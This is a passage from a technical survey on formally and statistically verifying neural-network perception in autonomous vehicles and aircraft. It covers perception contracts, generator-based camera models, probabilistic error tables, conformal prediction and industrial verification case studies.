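The size of the regions does not depend on how well the network performs, so Hsieh and colleagues have to measure how often its estimates fall inside them. They studied a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. Under favourable conditions, with finer regions and less variation in the surroundings, over 90% of the estimates fell inside. In some parts of the state space far fewer did, which they attribute to the strict invariant they required.

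Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from conformance. They fit the centre in a similar way, but choose the radius so that a set share of the sampled estimates falls inside before checking whether the system is safe. If it is not, they narrow the range of environments or starting states and repeat until they find a safe contract or a counterexample. In the example, a radius of 1.0 m at e = 2 gives estimates from 0.8 to 2.8, which is safe. If fog raises the radius to 1.5 m, the lowest estimate is 0.3, below the limit of 0.6, and the method would have to exclude fog.

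Li and colleagues applied this method to an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2,300 metres out and to a racing drone that flies through gates. These systems have 6 and 12 state variables, and their perception software combines neural networks with other programs, making it far too complex for network verifiers. The method only requires running the software on chosen pictures. Li and colleagues used it to find sets of lighting conditions under which the abstract system meets its requirement, as well as conditions that might make the landing unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon.

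To judge how far a sample can be trusted, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If p is the true share of conforming estimates, p̂ the share in a sample of n, and α the accepted chance of being wrong, then

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For a gap of one percentage point and α = 0.001, n is about 34,500. The inequality requires M to be fixed before sampling. The published algorithm fits M to the same data, so the figure strictly needs a fresh sample. The share also depends on how the sampling weights different states and surroundings, and a network that conforms 99% of the time overall might almost always fail in one rare situation.

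Even a reliable 99% falls far short of what the rule requires, because the correctness proof assumes that the contract always holds. With a camera that delivers ten pictures a second, such a contract would fail every ten seconds on average. The proof covers a system with M in place of the camera and the network, and the link from M to the real network rests on data, which in these studies came mostly from simulators.

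Miao and colleagues provide some evidence that this gap matters. They use a contract in reverse to compute which true states could have produced a given estimate, then let the controller act on the most dangerous one. If the maximum error is 1.4 m, an estimate of 1 m could mean a true offset anywhere from −0.4 to 2.4 m, and the controller would steer as if it were 2.4 m. They tested this correction on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which a car with camera-based cruise control had violated its safety requirement, and it kept the car safe in 33. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to contracts that did not fully conform to the network. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car was not simply driving very cautiously.

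### Joining an image generator to the network

A network verifier can prove conformance for every picture in a set if someone can describe the set. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes such a set with a second network, a generator that turns a position, a heading and two extra numbers into a picture of the runway. The extra numbers stand for variation that position and heading do not determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

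Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from the same 200-metre stretch of runway. During training, the generator competed with a second network that tried to tell its pictures from the originals. The generator was too complicated for the verifier, so they trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to imitate it. They then connected the simpler generator's output to the input of a taxiing network that reads pictures of 8 by 16 grey pixels. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 and outputs a pair of estimates.

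The rest of the analysis proceeds as it would for a controller that reads the state directly. Katz and colleagues divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and bound the steering angle for each cell over all values of the two extra numbers. They then follow the aircraft from cell to cell, either backwards from the edge of the runway or forwards from a set of starting states.

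Even in the worst case, an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays within 10 metres of the centreline. The exceptions are starting cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. From any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around it within 16 seconds and stays there. The two extra numbers may take new values at every step, so the proof covers surroundings that change in the most harmful way.

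All of this holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. To check how well these cover the training pictures, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one, counting a change of one pixel from white to black as 1. The worst match for their chosen generator was a picture in which the runway's edge line had a slightly different angle. A simpler generator trained directly against a discriminator missed whole sections of the centreline markings, so a proof based on it would not have covered them.

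A small distance is reassuring, but the proof still does not cover the training pictures themselves. It would cover them if it let every generated picture change by the measured distance, but Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated pictures and pixel noise to future work. They also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because pictures near the ends of the range had visible faults. This had little effect on the measured distances, but it shows that the set of pictures in the theorem depends on someone's visual judgment. The training data did not include other weather or other times of day.

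### Scaling up the generated camera

The cells make the analysis possible but reduce its precision. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) addresses two causes. First, the original method bounds the steering angle for a whole cell and discards which angle belongs to which state. The ranges of x and u grow for the same reason when a tool treats them as independent. Second, the method rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

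Cai and colleagues attach the equations of motion to the combined network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They also join several consecutive steps before rounding. For the taxiing aircraft, the final region around the centreline had 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the equations attached, and 240 with two steps joined. In their version of the experiment, the original method took 22 seconds of simulated time to settle, rather than the 16 that Katz and colleagues reported.

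Rounding caused a much larger error in their second example, a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The cells are 0.6 metres long and 0.3 metres per second wide, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but this is enough to take it over the boundary into the next cell, and the analysis then treats it as being anywhere in that cell. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set has advanced 60 metres and reached the obstacle, even though the car has hardly moved.

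The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells Cai and colleagues could prove safe with a convolutional network and with one that contains attention layers.

| Network | Safe, 1 step | Safe, 2 steps | Safe, 3 steps | Unsafe in simulation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Transformer | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |

Joining more than three steps took the verifier too long because each step adds another copy of the generator and the controller. Running the convolutional controller less often helped more. The undecided share fell from 38.7% at 20 decisions a second to 7.4% at ten and 3.5% at five. This gain comes from fewer roundings rather than safer driving, since the controller itself became slightly worse, with up to 4.4% more unsafe cells.

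The generator in the transformer version produces only 3,072 pixel values, though that is 24 times as many as the runway generator. Its four extra numbers vary by just 0.01 in each direction. If they have the same scale as those in the taxiing study, the proofs cover almost no change in the surroundings. Cai and colleagues say that scalability remains unsolved and that safety with generated pictures does not guarantee safety in the real world.

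Kaulen and colleagues report that the verification competition's queries about the taxiing network with a built-in generator require its output to stay within a fixed margin of a linear function of its inputs, separately for each region. Hsieh and colleagues estimate the same form of condition from data. Several verifiers settled every query in this set in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, so existing tools can decide conformance for a small network once a generator replaces the camera. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the generator. In the set that joins a generator to a distance estimator, a wrong distance could come from an error in the estimator or from a generated picture that shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

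A formula for the camera would avoid the need to train a generator. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build a mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations and prove that the resulting reachable sets are sound. For simple scenes, this describes the images more reliably than a trained generator does. Păsăreanu and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind, which follows a camera through a known three-dimensional scene, covers only one scene and one camera model. Estornell, Jung and Everett's proof is still about a model of the camera, but an engineer can inspect that model.

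### Where the difficulty goes

None of these methods proves the second premise for a real camera, so one can fairly object that composition has only moved the hard problem into the perception contract. Hsieh and colleagues themselves write that the problem has "shifted" to proving that M is an abstraction of the network, and that they will not attempt to solve it formally. A sceptic could add that the proof about M₁ was never the difficult part, because control engineers could bound the effect of a known measurement error long before anyone used neural networks.

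The contract replaces a vague worry about whether the network works well enough with a specific claim that others can test. For example, a single picture with a known position could refute the claim that the estimate is never more than 1.4 metres off within 2 metres of the centreline. The network can satisfy the contract without always being right, as the accepted errors in the TaxiNet table show. If the developers retrain the network or replace it with a larger one, the proof about M₁ still holds and they only need to repeat the tests. The contract can also guide the choice of controller, because one that steers back more gently may tolerate larger errors.

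This reply seems right as far as it goes, but "checkable" here means that tests can refute the contract, not establish it. Testing also requires the true position for every picture, which is easy to get in a simulator but laborious to get on a real taxiway. Someone must also decide which surroundings to include, and Miao and colleagues leave that to experts in the application. The proof about M₁ has a gap too, because it derives the contract from a model of the aircraft with three positions, three headings and exact motion, so the contract's reliability depends on how accurate that model is.

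The worst-case form of the rule also gives no guarantee after a single breach of A, although the aircraft may well recover. For a network known to break its contract occasionally, like both versions of TaxiNet, engineers need to know how often this happens and how likely it is to lead to a safety violation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes a probabilistic approach. It builds an abstraction of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and checks whether the guarantee still holds in the setting where the system will operate.

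## Modelling perception errors as probabilities estimated from data

A probabilistic abstraction replaces the camera and the perception network with a table of error probabilities. It suits a network like TaxiNet, which sometimes violates its worst-case contract, because it gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway instead of trying to prove that it never does. To estimate the error probabilities, engineers need to run the network on pictures labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. They do not need a description of the camera or access to the network's weights.

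### From a table of errors to a probability of failure

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for TaxiNet:

1. They divided the true position into five classes, each 3.2 metres wide, and the true heading into left, straight and right.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. Developers call this table of counts a confusion matrix.
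3. They divided each count by the total for its true class, which gives a probability.
4. They combined these probabilities with the controller and the aircraft's motion in a Markov model, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.
5. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

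For heading, the table of probabilities is:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all network outputs that lead the controller to a command that takes the aircraft from s to s′. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, so it should not turn. The network reports its position as central 84.2% of the time, right of centre 14.8% and left of centre 1.0%. The controller steers straight if the network reports both position and heading correctly, which has probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. It also steers straight if the network reports "right of centre, heading left", which adds 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045. The opposite error, "left of centre, heading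 right", adds almost nothing. The aircraft therefore goes straight about 61% of the time, turns right 27% and turns left 12%.

One wrong turn does not break either requirement, but a second mistake can. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects doubtful pictures. It compares neuron values in TaxiNet's later layers with patterns that the tool Prophecy had linked to large errors on other pictures. If a picture matches one of these patterns, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the pictures. Among the rest, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. Multiplying out three steps from the published tables and model code, starting on the centreline and heading straight, gives:

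| Failure within three steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the centreline | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Heading more than 35 degrees off | 1.7% | 0.8% |

PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to check a model of about 30 steps. The size of the network does not affect this time, because the model contains only the table.

The table simplifies the errors. A position of 1.5 metres reported as 1.7 counts as an error because the two values fall in different classes, and a single turn in the model moves the aircraft a full class sideways. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise.

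### Confidence intervals

The entries in the table are only estimates. None of the 398 pictures from the far left of the taxiway produced a report of "right of centre", so this mistake has a probability of zero in the model. If the true rate were 0.75%, about one in 20 samples of that size would still contain no such mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that TaxiNet does not confuse left with right, although their table includes eight such mistakes in the classes next to the centre.

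Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the result. FACT derives a formula for the failure probability in which the table entries are unknowns, uses the counts to compute a range for each entry, and then finds the formula's smallest and largest values over those ranges. The formula grows quickly with the number of steps, so FACT could handle only three steps within a two-hour limit, and only after they removed all the mistakes that never occurred in the data.

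Other researchers put the ranges directly into the model. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition has a lower and an upper probability, and the model checker uses the least favourable values within those limits. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses the same kind of model, in which each state consists of a true state and its estimate.

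To see how the ranges combine, suppose a car takes one picture in each of two distance zones and crashes if its detector misses the obstacle both times. In tests, the detector missed 50 of 500 pictures in the far zone and 5 of 500 in the near zone. The point estimates, 10% and 1%, give a crash probability of 0.1%. For 95% confidence in the result, an engineer can split the allowed 5% chance of error equally between the zones and compute a 97.5% confidence interval for each. The miss rates could then be as high as about 13% and 2.5%, and the crash probability about 0.3%, three times the point estimate. With 100 zones, each interval would need 99.95% confidence and would be even wider.

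More data narrows these intervals but does not correct for an error rate that changes within a zone. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on an artificial detector that detects the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. In a zone that covers both distances, the average is about 50%, which is wrong at either end no matter how many pictures are used. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the data and widen each interval by as much as the curve changes across the zone. Narrow zones need less widening but contain fewer pictures each, so their confidence intervals start out wider.

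They tested the method with a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They built the error table from 181,000 images from 500 drives at constant speed. To check the predictions, they ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The method's interval contained the true probability of stopping safely for every zone width they tried. A model built from point estimates never contained it, and confidence intervals without the extra widening did so only for narrow zones.

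The formal guarantee requires the fitted curve to change at least as much within each zone as the real error rate does, and this cannot be proved from the data. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because neighbouring pictures from the same drive look much alike. The 500 drives produced an average of 362 pictures each, but these 181,000 pictures contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

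### Errors that persist

Similarity between neighbouring pictures also affects the Markov model itself, which draws each error independently of the previous one, even though a low sun or a long shadow can spoil many pictures in a row.

Suppose a network makes an error in 1% of steps, and the system fails after two errors in a row. The probability of failure within 100 steps depends heavily on how the errors follow one another:

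| Chance that an error persists to the next step | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 9% |

If errors are independent, the probability that two given consecutive steps both contain errors is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and there are 99 such pairs. If each error has a 50% chance of continuing into the next step, a new series of errors must begin in about 0.5% of steps to keep the overall rate at 1%. Half of these series last at least two steps, so the system fails about once in 400 steps. If the chance of continuing is 90%, the same number of errors falls into fewer but longer series, so the system has fewer chances to fail. A system that tolerated several errors in a row would be much more sensitive to these long series.

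All three cases produce the same confusion matrix, so no analysis of that table can tell them apart. Confidence intervals do not help either, since they only show how precisely the 1% is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test pictures are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same during operation, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work. An engineer could instead include in the model's state whether the previous estimate was wrong. The data would then have to be sequences of pictures taken while the aircraft moves.

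The assumption is especially doubtful for TaxiNet's guard. In the model, the system takes up to ten pictures without moving, and each has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of the others. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then about 3 in 100 million. If each rejection were followed by another 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%.

### A separate table for each scenario

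Engineers can identify some causes of persistent errors in advance, such as lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet pictures into a bright and a dark set. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. In the dark, it also tended to err in one direction. Among the dark pictures in which the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, it classified 621 as "heading left" and only 499 correctly.

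Watson and colleagues build a Markov model for each lighting condition. They define a scenario as a fixed number of steps, 20 for TaxiNet, under one condition. For every starting state, they compute the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending in each of the other states. They can then join scenarios without analysing the individual steps again.

Suppose a system has two safe states, and one scenario has these effects:

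| Start | End in state 1 | End in state 2 | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| State 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% |

From state 1, two such scenarios in a row fail with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%.

This calculation requires a known sequence, but an engineer may not know when clouds will arrive or how long they will stay. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the starting probabilities, and a number ε, such that for every scenario:

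- If the start satisfies φ, the scenario fails with probability at most ε.
- The runs that did not fail satisfy φ again at the end.

Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The condition φ is like an inductive invariant, except that it restricts the probabilities of the states rather than the states themselves. In the example, φ could be that neither state has a probability above 70%. The worst starting distribution is then 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 2, from which a scenario fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. The state probabilities among the surviving runs always satisfy φ again, so two scenarios fail with probability at most 1 − 0.83², or 31%. Watson and colleagues use the same example but give ε as 15%, which is too low.

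The TaxiNet analysis computed the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps. It assumed at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and heading straight, and allowed the remaining probability to be distributed anywhere.

| Lighting | Failure within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
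| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table has the same effect as choosing light or dark again for every picture. Its result is about ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in good light and much too low for one that stays in the dark.

For lighting that changes in any order, Watson and colleagues found a suitable φ with ε = 30.6%. The resulting limit on the probability of failure is valid, but it rises from 52% for two scenarios to 97% for ten, so it soon becomes of little use. In bright light alone, they could use ε = 1%, which limits the probability of failure over ten scenarios to 9.6%.

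The other example is a simulated F1Tenth car, a small autonomous racing car that measures distances with a laser scanner. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's position and heading. The scenarios are straight, left-turn and right-turn pieces of track. From a good start, the car fails with probability 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Over a right turn, two straights and a left turn, the probability is 51.4%, probably because the car reaches the left turn off-centre. Starting on the right side of the track raises the failure probability for four left turns to 80.4%.

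When all three kinds of piece could appear in any order, the smallest ε found was 74%, too high to be useful. With only right turns and straights, it was 13%, so the probability of failure over four pieces is at most 43%, far above the 6.9% computed for four right turns. With straights alone, ε was zero because no mistake in the test data could lead to a crash in the model, but a larger test set might contain one that could.

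The saving in computing time depends on the length of the sequence. Preparing the TaxiNet scenarios took 80 seconds but needs to be done only once, and joining the prepared scenarios adds very little time, whatever their number or order. PRISM took 7 seconds to analyse two bright scenarios as one large model, and 482 seconds to analyse 64.

Using separate scenarios still assumes that errors within each one are independent, but a shadow across part of the taxiway could cause errors in several successive pictures. The F1Tenth analysis also takes the current piece of track as given, but a real car would have to detect it. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are so coarse.

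### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the sampling method that NNV offers for large networks, can also give a range for a network's errors without dividing the state into classes. For the size of TaxiNet's position errors, it would work as follows:

1. Collect n labelled pictures that the developers did not use for training. These are the calibration data.
2. Run the network on each and sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
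3. For a guarantee of 1 − α, take the error at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

With 999 pictures and α = 1%, the limit is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the next picture's error will be at most 1.4 metres with probability at least 99%. This guarantee requires only that the new picture and the calibration pictures be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new picture's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it does not exceed the limit. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. A new camera, or fog that was absent from the calibration data, breaks exchangeability.

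The 99% is an average over all pictures, so the error rate can be much higher in the dark. The share of estimates that conform to a perception contract has the same limitation.

The guarantee is much weaker for a whole run than for a single picture. In the hand-worked vehicle example, the controller tolerates estimation errors of up to 1.4 metres. If each picture has a 1% chance of exceeding this limit, the risks over 100 pictures could add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee for the run. To be 99% sure of all 100 pictures by adding up the risks, the engineer needs α = 0.01%, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration pictures. Alternatively, the engineer can calibrate on complete runs and record the largest error in each. With 99 runs, the largest of these errors is a 99% limit for the next run. This works even if errors persist within a run, provided the runs are exchangeable.

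NNV itself can apply the method to a network's outputs. Kaulen and colleagues list this option for the 2025 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues list it for 2026. NNV's Python successor, n2v, offers a similar method. For a property about a box of inputs, someone has to choose how to draw the samples, because the property applies equally to every input in the box.

This choice matters most for rare inputs. Suppose a counterexample requires each of 30 pixels to be in the upper half of its allowed range. With uniform sampling, about one input in a billion meets this condition. A conformal range could miss all of these inputs and still satisfy a guarantee of 99.9999%, whereas a sound verifier could not report the property as proved.

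### Probabilities or worst cases

A statistical guarantee only limits how often something goes wrong, and it depends on the data resembling the inputs the system will encounter. A worst-case proof depends instead on the chosen set of inputs being large enough.

Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that probabilities are the natural choice for perception, since images vary randomly with the surroundings and no trained network is always right. Developers already compute confusion matrices, so the method fits into their existing work. Watson and colleagues add that a contract cannot show how safe a system is once the network violates it, whether on one image in a thousand or on every second one.

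The main argument for worst-case proofs is that they need no assumption about how often situations occur or whether errors persist. They also cover an attacker who looks for the one bad input, and rare cases like the high-speed ACAS Xu collision that Bak and Tran's random simulations did not find. Statistical evidence also requires many trials when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million trials, an engineer needs about three million independent trials without a failure.

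A single model can combine worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the rounding of the car's position and speed as a worst case, and only the detector as random. For each combination of position and speed, the model checker selects the least favourable next state the car could reach. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the car stops in time, provided the intervals for the detector are correct.

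## What has been verified in industry and what certification asks for

Most published proofs about industrial networks cover one component on its own, and most show that its output is stable near recorded inputs. The table lists seven documented cases, which are too few for statistics. Companies also have little reason to publish failures, so the sample probably makes verification look more successful than it is.

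| Network and its job | Size | Property | Method | Result | Left to the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing landing monitor, warns of collisions | 8 inputs, 256 hidden neurons | Same warning near 100 simulated encounters | Exact solver | 95 to 98 proved, depending on the size of the change | Abandoning the landing in time |
| Boeing object detector, recognises obstacles in pictures | 195,075 inputs, about 100,000 neurons | Same answer near 20 pictures | Exact solver | 20 proved for the smallest change, none for the largest | Pictures that the network classifies wrongly |
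| Airbus stress predictor, for planning maintenance | 216 inputs, 330 hidden neurons, 81 outputs | Stable stress estimates near 1,000 test points | Search for counterexamples, CROWN, exact solver | About 55% proved, 45% refuted | Loads far from the test points, and the maintenance decision |
| Airbus braking-distance estimator (toy version) | 6 inputs, 12 hidden neurons | "Land" for every input in a box | Intervals | Undecided | Correct data on weight and weather, and the pilots' response |
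| Collins remaining-life estimator | 400 to 800 inputs, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | Robustness, monotonicity, if-then rules | Several verifiers | 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples in the 2026 competition | Readings far from the test data, and the maintenance decision |
| CERN cooling-tower controller | not stated | Which fan speeds the network can command | Static verification | Engineers checked selected properties | The temperature over time |
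| Elevator fault detector | 187 inputs, 48 to 192 hidden neurons | Same fault class, stable severity estimate | Over-approximation | 5 of 9 proved for the class, 0 of 9 for severity | Turning raw measurements into inputs, and the repair |

### Small networks with physical inputs

Boeing's landing monitor was by far the easiest to verify. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied it in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. When an aircraft is landing at an airport without a control tower, the monitor uses the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground to estimate the probability that they will collide. If the estimate exceeds a threshold for any vehicle, the aircraft abandons the landing and makes another approach.

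The verifier, Venus, translates a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, here whether each ReLU is on or off. Venus does not support the network's last step, a sigmoid, which turns a number z into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). But the sigmoid rises with z and equals 0.75 at z = ln 3 (about 1.10), so the probability stays above the 0.75 threshold exactly when z stays above ln 3, which Venus can check.

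Kouvaros and colleagues took 100 simulated encounters whose outcomes the network had predicted correctly, 50 safe and 50 ending in a collision, and let all eight inputs change by up to ε. No change to the safe encounters triggered a false warning, even at ε = 1.5. Some change could suppress the warning in 2 of the 50 collision encounters at ε = 0.05 and in 5 at ε = 1.5. Each query took the Venus verifier less than a second.

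These few counterexamples may not be faults. A changed input describes a different encounter, and in some of those encounters the vehicles would miss each other, so the network should not give a warning. Kouvaros and colleagues also suspect this. When they changed one input at a time, the network was most sensitive to the other vehicle's speed, and a slower vehicle may arrive too late to collide. A better property would require a warning exactly when the changed encounter ends in a collision, but stating that property requires a model of how both vehicles move.

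The Collins remaining-life estimator has the widest range of properties of these cases. Its if-then rules already fit the standard form of a property. Monotonicity compares two runs, but engineers can express it as a property of a single network by joining two copies of the estimator. One copy takes x as input and the other takes x + d, where every entry of d is zero or positive. If larger readings mean more wear, the verifier has to prove that the second estimate never exceeds the first. The joined network has twice as many neurons, and a verifier that bounds the two copies separately loses the relation between them.

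Airbus's braking-distance estimator has even fewer inputs. It is a surrogate, a network that imitates a slow physical calculation, and it supports a warning that the aircraft might overrun the runway. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban explains the verification on a toy version with six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope), each normalised to range from −1 to 1. The network recommends landing if the estimated distance is shorter than the 2,500-unit runway.

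Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to about 5,590 for the distance, which is too coarse to prove the property even though the network has only 12 hidden neurons. Most of the excess comes from two neurons in the last hidden layer, which can add at most 2,400 and 3,180 to the distance. They can't reach these limits together, because the first does so only when a certain neuron in the previous layer is 119, and the second only when that same neuron is 0. In fact, the second neuron is zero whenever the first is large, and the true distance never exceeds 2,401, so the property holds.

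Urban also discusses hypersafety properties, such as monotonicity, which compare several runs of a network. For a braking estimator, monotonicity might mean that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter estimated distance.

### Tolerances that a correct model would break

Another Airbus surrogate estimates the stress in parts of an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. Maintenance programmes usually assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had similarly hard use, but fast stress estimates could let planners base maintenance on each aircraft's own flight history. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues verified prototypes of this surrogate at 1,000 test points.

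The property lets every load change by up to 5% and limits how much each of the 81 stress values may change in response. A stress of up to 10 in size may change by 1, and a larger one by 5%. Engineers at Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, which cannot cover the combinations of 216 changing loads. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced sampling with three steps:

1. Search for a counterexample with gradients, separately for each output.
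2. Try to prove the property with CROWN at the points where the search found nothing.
3. Give the remaining points to an exact solver similar to Venus.

The results for two networks, which differ in how many times training went through the data, were:

| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample found by search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
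| Time for all three steps | 17 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The steps settled every point and were 3 to 16 times faster than the exact solver alone. But the networks failed at almost half the points, and longer training did not help. A point counts as a failure if any of the 81 outputs breaks its limit, and some outputs broke theirs far more often than others.

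The property itself may cause many of these failures. Loads can partly cancel each other, so a small percentage change in the loads can cause a much larger percentage change in the stress. Suppose the true stress is 3a − 2b and both loads are 20. The stress is then 20, and the property allows it to change by at most 5%, or 1. If a rises by 5% to 21 and b falls by 5% to 19, the stress becomes 25, so a network that reproduced the physics exactly would violate the property.

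The allowed change also drops abruptly, from 1 at a stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above 10, and does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples above 10 and almost none below. They suggest training future networks for stability and checking whether looser limits would be feasible.

Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina had similar trouble with elevators in *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks*. One of their networks classifies the cause of a fault as an ageing pulley, a damaged bearing or sliding, and another estimates its severity. Siemens simulated the elevator journeys, and engineers at WEG condensed each journey into 187 numbers and scaled them to between 0 and 1.

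For the fault class, the verifier pyNeVer proved robustness to changes of 0.001 in networks of all three sizes and to changes of 0.01 in two of them, but to changes of 0.1 in none. For the severity estimate, it could not prove the property for any network or size of change. Network size did not cause these failures, since every query took less than half a minute.

The severity property requires the estimate to change by less than twice the largest change in any input. Near a recorded journey, a network is roughly linear, so if all 187 inputs change by ε in the least favourable direction, the output changes by about ε times the sum of its sensitivities to the individual inputs. This sum must therefore stay below about 2, an average of about 0.011 per input. A useful estimator may well need to react more strongly, and a smaller ε does not help, because the allowed change in the output shrinks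 in proportion.

Guidotti and colleagues interpret the nine failures as counterexamples, but their algorithm over-approximates, so some may be spurious. The 187 input numbers all come from the same few sensors and cannot change independently, so the box of inputs includes combinations that no journey produces. It may also leave out realistic inputs, since a small disturbance in one sensor might move several numbers by more than ε.

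The exact calculations in these cases were feasible because the networks have only a few hundred neurons. Boeing, Airbus and the elevator team neither abstracted their networks nor split them between layers, and had little need to at these sizes. They lacked a property that would separate every good network from every dangerous one, which more computing power cannot provide.

### A network that reads pictures

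Boeing's second system was much harder to verify. Its network classifies the obstacle in pictures taken during an aircraft's approach as a vehicle, a person or, when its confidence in both is low, a novel object. Boeing trained the network only on vehicles and people, and tested its detection of novel objects with pictures of airplanes.

The network has only about 10,000 parameters, judging by its published layer sizes, which is fewer than an ACAS Xu network has. But each filter slides over a picture of 255 by 255 pixels, which produces roughly 100,000 neurons. At first Venus ran out of memory or time while still constructing the optimisation problem, so Kouvaros and colleagues changed Venus to use the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. They then checked 20 pictures that the network had classified correctly, with a two-hour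 limit for each.

| Largest change per colour value | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels is about 0.004. An ordinary picture file cannot store a change of 0.0001 or 0.001, so every proof in the table covers only one storable picture, the original. Running the network once on that picture gives the same information. Only the largest change, about two and a half brightness steps, is big enough to produce other storable pictures, and Venus proved nothing at that size. In one counterexample of that size, the network reports a vehicle as a novel object.

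Kouvaros and colleagues point out that Venus is complete, so it would eventually resolve the remaining cases with a longer time limit, but they do not estimate how long that would take. A current GPU-based verifier would probably do better, judging by the proofs for larger image classifiers in the 2026 competition.

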